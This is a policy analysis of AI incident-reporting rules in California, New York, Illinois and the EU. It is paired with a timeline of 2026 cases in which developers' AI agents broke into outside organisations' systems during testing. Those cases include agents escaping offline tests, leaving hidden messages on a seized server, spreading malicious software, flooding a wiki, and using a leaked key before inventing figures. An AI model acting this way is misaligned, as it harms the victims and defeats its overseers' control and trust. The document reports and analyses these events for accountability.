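The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", which can be one of four things:

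- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury" (exfiltration means moving or copying them out of the developer's systems);
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

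A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user.

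If a human thief stole a developer's model weights, the loss would not qualify, even if the developer valued them at more than $1 billion, because the model would have done none of these things. A fall in the developer's share price doesn't count as property damage.

Of the four kinds of incident, only deception by a model can be reportable before anyone is harmed. Oddly, a developer may well have to report that a model tricked its monitoring and copied its own weights to an outside server, but if a criminal copies the weights there, the developer has no duty to report it until someone is injured.

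The 24-hour rule does not close this gap. A developer must warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if it learns that a critical safety incident could very soon kill or seriously injure someone. But the rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. Read literally, it would not require a developer to give a warning after learning that terrorists had stolen its model's weights and were planning an attack. A court might read the rule more broadly, since lawmakers presumably wanted warnings to come before anyone was hurt.

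Some summaries of these laws describe the weight-theft clause too broadly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that companies must report unauthorised access that leads to "injuries or damages". MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists unauthorised access to model weights as reportable in Illinois and leaves out the injury condition.

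SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice, which is likely to cause confusion. The second definition, in the part of the law that protects whistleblowers, also covers thefts that cause "damage to, or loss of, property". It helps determine which employees the law protects, but does not extend the developer's duty to report.

The state could still learn from a whistleblower about a theft that the company had no duty to report. An employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents may tell the attorney general about a danger, and the company may not retaliate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

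### The broader trigger that New York dropped

New York's legislature originally passed a law that could have covered a theft of model weights before anyone was hurt. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to report the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights if the event provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

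A developer could also have disputed whether a theft met that condition. Theft by a criminal gang probably would have, but theft by a commercial rival that wanted to save on training costs might not have, even though the rival could then lose the weights to someone more dangerous.

This version never took effect. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law. Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise that took much of its text from California's law. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The current definition, in New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, has the same injury condition as SB 53.

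The compromise kept the 72-hour deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. The section doesn't specify which applies if the two dates differ. A developer that took three weeks to reach a formal determination would prefer the later date, and the state would presumably insist on the earlier one.

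Illinois avoids this problem by using only reasonable belief. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* otherwise matches the theft part of California's definition of a critical safety incident word for word. The governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, or on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

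From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. These frameworks must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights, so an auditor could find a theft that the developer had no duty to report. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a copy and a summary, but it may redact details to protect its trade secrets or security.

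New York's new office might be able to restore part of the broader trigger by regulation. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows it to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. If the office required reports of thefts that caused no harm, developers could object that lawmakers had considered such a rule and removed it.

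### Five days under the EU's Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must do so "without undue delay", but the article sets no deadline in days. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

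The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) supplies the deadlines. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) A developer that signs the Code agrees to send its first report within these periods, except in exceptional circumstances:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
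| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadline for reporting a theft of model weights is shorter than the deadline for reporting a death. This makes sense if quick reports are meant to prevent further harm, because the worst effects of a theft are probably still to come. The state laws, by contrast, require a report only after an injury.

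The Code defines the theft of weights broadly, to cover "access or transfer of weights" from secure storage by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. Opening the files might therefore count even if the intruder left no sign of copying them, as under New York's breach notification law. A developer must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved, so it can't wait for a final forensic report.

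The Code's legal basis is weaker than its wording suggests. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions take priority over the Code's own, so a developer that missed the Code's five-day deadline for reporting stolen model weights could argue that the theft was not a serious incident because it had hurt nobody. The Commission could reply that weights are property and that copying them seriously harms that property.

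Developers also don't have to sign the Code, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may demonstrate compliance with the Act in other ways. A developer that doesn't sign has only the words "without undue delay" to go by, much like a company in one of the 28 US states without a deadline for breach notices. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents concerns Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems, and doesn't address reports under Article 55.

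Under the Code, developers must look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell outsiders how to report a problem. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission wants developers to track relevant information in advance because it is often scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents, but lets them choose the method.

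### Weights copied, nobody yet hurt

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a large developer's security team finds that an intruder has copied the weights of its best model. The developer sells the model in the EU and has signed the Code. On 1 September someone uses the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. On 10 September investigators tell the developer that the attacker used its model.

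| Rule | First report due | Days since the developer found the theft |
|---|---|---|
| New York's original 2025 text, if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm | 4 March | 3 |
| EU Code of Practice | 6 March | 5 |
| California's breach law, if the intruder had copied residents' Social Security numbers instead | 31 March | 30 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 13 September | 196 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 13 September | 196 |
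| California's SB 53 | 25 September | 208 |

A Californian whose Social Security number the intruder had copied would be entitled to a letter in March, even if nobody ever misused the number, but the developer would not have to tell the state about the stolen model until September. If the developer learned in September that further deaths were imminent, it would have 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority in any of the three states.

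The developer would also have reported on time in every state. In California, a researcher who counted from the day the developer discovered a critical safety incident would record a delay of at most 15 days, although the developer had known about the theft for almost seven months.

The state deadlines might never start. The attacker would run the stolen model on their own machines, so the developer would have no logs of the attack. Malicious code doesn't necessarily show which model wrote it. Unless investigators seized the attacker's computers or an informant came forward, the developer might never connect the death to the theft.

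Many breach laws also make notice depend on harm, but the test is whether future harm is likely. Even Kentucky's lenient law requires notice when the company reasonably believes the breach will cause identity theft or fraud. SB 53's clause on the theft of model weights has no such provision for expected injuries.

Once an AI incident qualifies, the state AI laws are stricter than most breach laws. None of the three extends the deadline because police have asked for silence or because the investigation is unfinished, while California's 30-day deadline for breach notices allows both extensions. A report to a government office is less likely than a public letter to alert a suspect, so developers need a police exception less.

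If the intruder in this example had also taken customer records, the breach laws could apply. A listed developer that judged the theft material would also have to tell investors within four business days. Either disclosure could make the theft public months before SB 53 required a report.

Developers should have to report confirmed unauthorized copying of a frontier model's weights even if no one is injured. Such incidents should be rare enough for a small office to handle. The arguments for an injury condition only justify excluding trivial access. "Unauthorized access" could include an engineer who opens a file without the right permission, and a regulator that received hundreds of such reports might miss the serious ones. Each report would also describe a weakness in a developer's security, which a breach of the regulator could expose.

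### Confidential reports and optional corrections

California requires a report to include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it and whether it involved internal use of the model. Like the state's breach letters, the report need not include the date of discovery. The Office of Emergency Services will therefore have trouble measuring reporting delays unless it asks for that date or developers volunteer it.

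Corrections are optional in all three states. A developer that learns more "may file an amended report". If a company first reported access to a server but not the copying of weights, this provision would not expressly require it to correct the report, though knowingly misleading the state would carry other legal risks.

The Code's rules on corrections are much stricter. The first report must cover the chain of events, the harm, the model involved and the developer's response, among other things, and the developer must record what it does not yet know. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. A final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days of the resolution. In the example, the first update would be due by 3 April. The Code requires the start and end dates of the incident but, like California, not the date of discovery.

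SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, which otherwise allows anyone to request state records. The legislature said the exemption was needed because a report might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. Journalists, customers and rival developers therefore cannot obtain a report through a public records request.

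California's officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The law doesn't require officials to warn other developers, even though the same intruder might be inside those developers' systems.

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or security. Few companies train models of this size, so even a brief account of a single incident could reveal which company it was about. A report of no incidents would be hard to interpret, because a year with several thefts but no known injuries could also lead to one.

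Confidentiality spares developers public embarrassment, but it also removes one reason to delay reporting. A company that fears headlines or lawsuits more than it fears regulators should be more willing to file a report that journalists and customers cannot request.

A developer may choose not to tell the public about a theft, but SB 53 prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A company could break this rule by assuring the public that its weights were safe when it knew an intruder had copied them. The SEC's $35 million penalty against Yahoo was likewise for misleading investors, not for missing a notification deadline.

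SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A secrecy clause in a defence contract might therefore override the duty to report. The law does not require developers to disclose whether they have such contracts.

### Penalties for late reports

The maximum penalty under California's SB 53, $1 million per violation, is small for the companies it applies to. Only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, can incur it, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report. A company just above that threshold takes in $1 million about every 17 and a half hours. SB 53 doesn't specify whether each day of delay is a separate violation.

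New York's original bill set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The compromise cut them to $1 million and $3 million, the same as in Illinois. In each of the three states, only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

The EU's maximum fine rises with a developer's yearly sales. At 3%, a developer with $500 million in sales could be fined $15 million, and one with $20 billion could be fined $600 million. The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum for a report that is a week late, but even a small fraction of it could exceed the state penalties.

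SB 53 also penalises large developers that don't follow their own published safety frameworks. If a framework promised to tell the government about stolen weights within 72 hours, breaking that promise could cost the developer up to $1 million, even if nobody had been injured. A developer can therefore bind itself to report incidents that the law wouldn't otherwise require it to report, but the risk of a penalty also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against making the promise.

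### The first enforcement tests

No case has yet tested whether a developer reported an incident on time. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (2 October) that Bonta later served the company with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for information.

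The subpoena seeks details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. In a statement, Bonta said developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks. The statement does not address reporting or mention SB 53. A case about late reporting would be hard to base on SB 53 unless the attack had caused an injury or catastrophic harm, or the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

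On 6 December 2026, the EU was still gathering information from OpenAI and Anthropic, though news reports differ about how far it had gone. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" them. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson's later statement that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The article adds that, according to Bloomberg's sources, formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January.

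The AI Office had reason to use its formal powers. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests went to providers around the world of the most advanced models. The topics included security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Stanciuc, the Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had hit any EU-based organisations.

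OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence in the AI Act's research exemption, because both companies' models escaped during testing. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies to such incidents. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the escapes as failures to assess risk during internal research.

The European Union's *Recital 115* offers the Commission some support, since it says developers should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". But a recital explains the purpose of an EU law and cannot create a duty that the law's articles do not contain. If the exemption covers everything a developer does before release, the theft of an unreleased model's weights could also fall outside Article 55, even though that model may be the developer's most capable.

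### Proposals to detect and report more incidents

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, about a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It had lobbied against the law the year before. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wanted stronger security requirements throughout development.

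Mandatory monitoring could reveal thefts that a company would otherwise miss, as Yahoo says it missed the one in 2013. But OpenAI's request, as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it, would not remove the injury condition, so a developer could detect a theft of model weights and still have no duty to report it.

The main objection to OpenAI's proposal is its cost to rivals. The technology executive Darren Kimura told Quiroz-Gutierrez that large companies may already have the resources to absorb the expense, while their competitors may not. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The objection is weaker against a duty to report thefts a company has already discovered, because writing a short report costs far less than monitoring every training run.

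One bill in Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, including attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to Merken and Scarcella. Senators are also considering a "duty of care", under which companies would have to show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. One version would let the commerce secretary ask for evidence. The reporting bill could reveal incidents before anyone was injured, but because it is about the behaviour of models, it might not cover a theft by a human intruder.

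Research on incident reporting can have the same gap. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons for the United States from nine safety-critical industries, but it excludes security incidents in which outsiders compromise a model.

Supporters of a federal law can point to the differences between state laws. Pozza, Scott and White, writing for the law firm Wiley, object that New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline add to the separate state standards, in tension with the Trump administration's policy. A developer can solve most of the deadline problem by sending every report within 72 hours. Different definitions of an incident would cause more trouble, but the three states now use nearly the same one.

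Regulators in California and New York may accept compliance with a federal reporting requirement in place of their own if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent. A federal rule could add a duty to report stolen model weights before anyone is hurt. A federal law could instead override the state laws and require less, which some developers might prefer.

California's review is unlikely to close the gap. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not its definition of "critical safety incident". New York's annual reports will have to include any recommended changes to the state's law, but the first report is not due until 2028.

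Infectious disease reporting shows how a trigger can work without proof of harm. Under the International Health Regulations, a government has 24 hours after assessing an outbreak to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if it may constitute an international emergency. Officials consider four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
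- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO. It must also report even a single case of smallpox or a few other diseases, without waiting to see whether anyone dies or it spreads.

An AI law could always require a report when a frontier model's weights are copied without permission, as disease-reporting rules do for smallpox. In less clear cases, such as when an intruder reaches a server that holds weights but there is no sign of copying, the developer could answer a short list of questions. These might cover whether the model could do serious harm without its safeguards, whether the intruder seemed skilled enough to remove them, and whether the developer's logs were good enough to rule out copying. Logs too poor to rule it out would be a reason to report.

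This approach would produce some false alarms, and developers would still answer the questions about their own incidents. Governments have sometimes kept quiet about outbreaks because they feared losing trade and tourism, and a developer might similarly fear losing customers or investors. The WHO therefore also considers reports from other sources and can ask a government to verify them. The government must give an initial reply within 24 hours. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept reports from the public, but SB 53 does not expressly let it demand a reply from the developer. With that power, the office could demand an answer about a rumoured theft of model weights without waiting for the developer to report it.

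## How long AI developers took to disclose incidents caused by their models

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers. The models were being trained or tested, and the developers had not meant them to attack real targets. In the three cases with known dates, the developers told the victims one day, three days and 29 days after discovering the break-ins.

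The table lists the cases in the order in which the public learned of them.

| | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to the victim | First public account | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July, without naming OpenAI; 21 July, by OpenAI | The victim, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Claude and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July; one not yet reached by 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
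| Meta and one company | Date not given | Probably late July | Date not given | 5 or 6 August | The Information |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | Probably late July | Contacted; date not given | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |

These dates give the following delays. For Hugging Face, the publication delay runs to OpenAI's own announcement.

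| | Detection delay | Reporting delay | Publication delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 2 days |
| Anthropic | 3 to 4 months for the earliest incidents | 3 days | 6 days |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | 1 to 2 weeks, if Meta learned in late July |
| Google | 2 to 3 months | Unknown | 7 to 8 weeks |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 54 days | 29 days | 43 days |

Press reports often measure disclosure time from the break-in rather than its discovery, which makes a developer look slower to report than it was. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*, measures it this way. By OpenAI's dates, eight of those days passed before its monitoring raised an alert. The "nearly three months" that OpenAI took to tell Australia also includes 54 days before the break-in was discovered.

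### Hugging Face caught the intruder first

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, detected and stopped the intruder without OpenAI's help. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

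OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI described what happened next in a technical report. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside its research systems, but at first nobody connected this with Hugging Face. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI concluded that its models were probably responsible, told Hugging Face that day and published a statement on 21 July.

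OpenAI's discovery was partly luck. The agents set off the alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems six days after the Hugging Face break-in ended. If they had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. Around 26 May an internal team noticed agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June the monitoring tool flagged agents moving through the network, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal software server. They took it offline, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

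According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know at the time that agents had been leaving messages for one another on that server. At Yahoo, too, one team had information that the people who needed it lacked. The Hugging Face break-in had not yet happened, so these signs do not change its discovery date. But if a law had required developers to report any unauthorised internet access by a model, the reporting period could have started in late May.

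In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) named only Hugging Face as a victim and described its findings as preliminary. On 28 July the company added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts in other evaluations. The technical report of 26 August, 36 days after the first statement, gave the scale of the break-in. The agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

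OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the company's response from 19 July. CrowdStrike, a security firm working for OpenAI, helped validate the company's main findings, but the evidence for the one-day reporting delay still comes largely from OpenAI itself.

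### The Medicare statistics portal

The Medicare case has the most detailed timeline because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on them. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that publishes totals for health spending and drug subsidies. Services Australia, which runs the portal, had not noticed the break-in.

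| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 14 September | They begin checking whether the flaw is real | 87 |
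| 15 September | They confirm it, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other national cybersecurity officials have heard | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

Sources give different dates for the break-in. Some reports give 18 June because it was still that date in the United States. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, gives 18 July, which would shorten the detection delay to 25 days. The government's documents support the June date.

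After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs and found the incident. The documents show only that its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. If the team found it before that date, the detection delay was shorter than 54 days and the reporting delay was longer than 29 days.

OpenAI says it waited so that it could finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It had done so with Hugging Face within a day, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the attacker, whereas Services Australia did not know about the Medicare break-in. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack two weeks after documenting the Medicare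 break-in and 15 days before telling Services Australia about it.

The way OpenAI gave notice caused further delay. It sent five paragraphs about a "security vulnerability", signed "Best", to an inbox meant for tips from the public. This was consistent with its policy for reporting flaws in other organisations' software, under which it prefers to use security email addresses and generally follows the recipient's own procedure. A security researcher who spotted a flaw might send a similar email, but OpenAI's agent had also used the flaw to break in, so the agency needed to find out what the agent had done as well as fix the flaw.

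OpenAI disclosed the break-in in the email. It wrote that the model had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to personal information, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing on 22 September.

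Services Australia also contributed to the delay. Its security team checked the inbox once a day and did not find the email for almost 36 hours. A weekend then passed before the team began to check the flaw, and the agency took 12 days to ask OpenAI for details. A phone call from OpenAI to a senior security official would probably have saved several days. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, earlier in September and did not mention the breach.

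The government, not OpenAI, chose when to tell the public. The released messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. So the last 14 days of the timeline are poor evidence of how long an AI developer would wait to publish. They do show how a victim can add to the delay. The agency had good reason to confirm and fix the vulnerability before drawing attention to it.

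Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable. OpenAI apologised on 29 September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee in October and described new security measures, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

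### One testing company, three developers

Anthropic, Meta and Google had hired Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can hack. A mistake in the set-up gave their models internet access during tests that should have been offline. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July, so the three companies learned of similar incidents at about the same time, but they disclosed them very differently.

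Anthropic moved fastest. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. It stopped its hacking tests that day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three affected organisations, one of which it could not reach. The other two had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

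Anthropic's notices may not have reached everyone affected. In one incident, a Claude model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic says it notified the three organisations and the public registry that hosted the software, but does not mention contacting the owners of the other systems.

Meta's case became public through the press. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cited people familiar with the matter, who said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems. Reuters (2026) dates Meta's statement to Wednesday 5 August, while Fortune (2026) dates the first press report to the following day. Meta said it was investigating and planned to publish more once it had established the facts, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. If Meta was already preparing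 an announcement, the leak may have brought it forward by only a few days.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that Google said nothing publicly about the three break-ins for nearly two months, and commented only because *The Wall Street Journal* asked it to. Google confirmed them on 18 September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that it had contacted the affected companies. If it did so in July, it may have told its victims as quickly as Anthropic did.

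Google said the episode was not misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human values and safety goals. According to the company, the model had mistakenly treated real companies as part of the exercise and stopped each time it detected the error. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model "acted appropriately", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026).

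Anthropic similarly considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, but it disclosed them anyway. They were more serious than Google's, since one model kept attacking after recognising that the target was real and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. This gave Anthropic a stronger reason to publish, but it doesn't make Google's reason a good one. Other developers that used the same kind of test would have wanted to know what happened, whatever the model believed at the time.

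### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

Another incident that OpenAI had not made public led to its rules for future disclosures. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the incident, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

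OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki incident for weeks and kept it quiet while dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face break-in, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI replied that it had treated the wiki posts as misalignment, similar to examples it had already shared, and the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident. Security teams have established procedures for telling victims, but OpenAI said that neither it nor other AI developers had a clear standard for reporting misalignment.

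The company announced its framework on 16 September. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe three tracks:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer |

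An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers disagree, but the decision stays within the company. OpenAI says it favours transparency even when it is unsure how significant an incident is, and that it may publish an initial notice before finishing an investigation. Legal and security obligations can still delay the details.

The framework covers models that act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight, among other forms of misalignment. It is much broader in this respect than California's SB 53, because a case can qualify without injuring anyone or affecting an outside organisation. But Google's explanation illustrates a gap. If a company's reviewers decide that a model broke into a real business by honest mistake, they may conclude that the incident is not misalignment and leave it unpublished.

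The two numerical targets would probably not have applied to either of OpenAI's break-ins in the first table, since both involved third parties and would have gone on the slowest track. The targets are also for telling the public. A separate target for telling the victim, even one as long as 12 business days, would have addressed the main complaint in the Medicare case. OpenAI documented that break-in by 12 August, so the target date would have been 28 August, 13 days before it sent the email.

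OpenAI published six cases with the framework, on a new page for misalignment reports. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all of them involved unreleased models or training runs. In one, a model looking for company earnings used a leaked key to an online service, then made up the figures when it still couldn't find them. The earliest incident dated from October 2025, about 11 months before publication. All six incidents preceded the framework, so they aren't evidence of whether OpenAI keeps to its targets.

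The six incidents did not include the Medicare break-in, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. OpenAI had a reasonable ground for leaving it out, because the agency had confirmed the flaw only the day before and publicity might have attracted other intruders. Still, readers could not assume the new page was complete.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's later disclosures met the targets. To check, an outsider would need to know when an employee flagged each case, when reviewers chose its track, and when OpenAI published it. If the count starts only when reviewers choose a track, a case could wait for weeks before that without missing its target. Reviewers could also move a difficult case to the slower track. OpenAI could settle most of these doubts by printing the dates of discovery and review at the top of each report, which would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

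### What five cases can show

The five cases came to light largely because of one discovery, so they are not independent. Hugging Face noticed its intruder in July, and OpenAI found out that its own models were responsible. Anthropic reviewed its records because of OpenAI's announcement and contacted Irregular, which notified other developers that month. OpenAI then found the Medicare break-in during a wider review. The detection delays therefore depend mostly on how long before July each incident happened. If Hugging Face had missed the intruder, the developers might have discovered the other incidents much later or not at all.

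The developers already had evidence of several of these incidents in their records. Anthropic had held transcripts of its incidents for up to nearly four months, but found the incidents within two days once it looked. OpenAI also learned of the Medicare break-in from records of old runs. Routine review of such records could help developers detect incidents sooner.

Of the five known cases, only Anthropic's was first made public by the developer. The victim or its government revealed two of the others, and the press revealed the other two. Services Australia and at least two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing, so a developer that stayed silent would have had a fair chance of keeping such an incident secret. The five cases are therefore weak evidence of how many others occurred or how slowly developers handled those.

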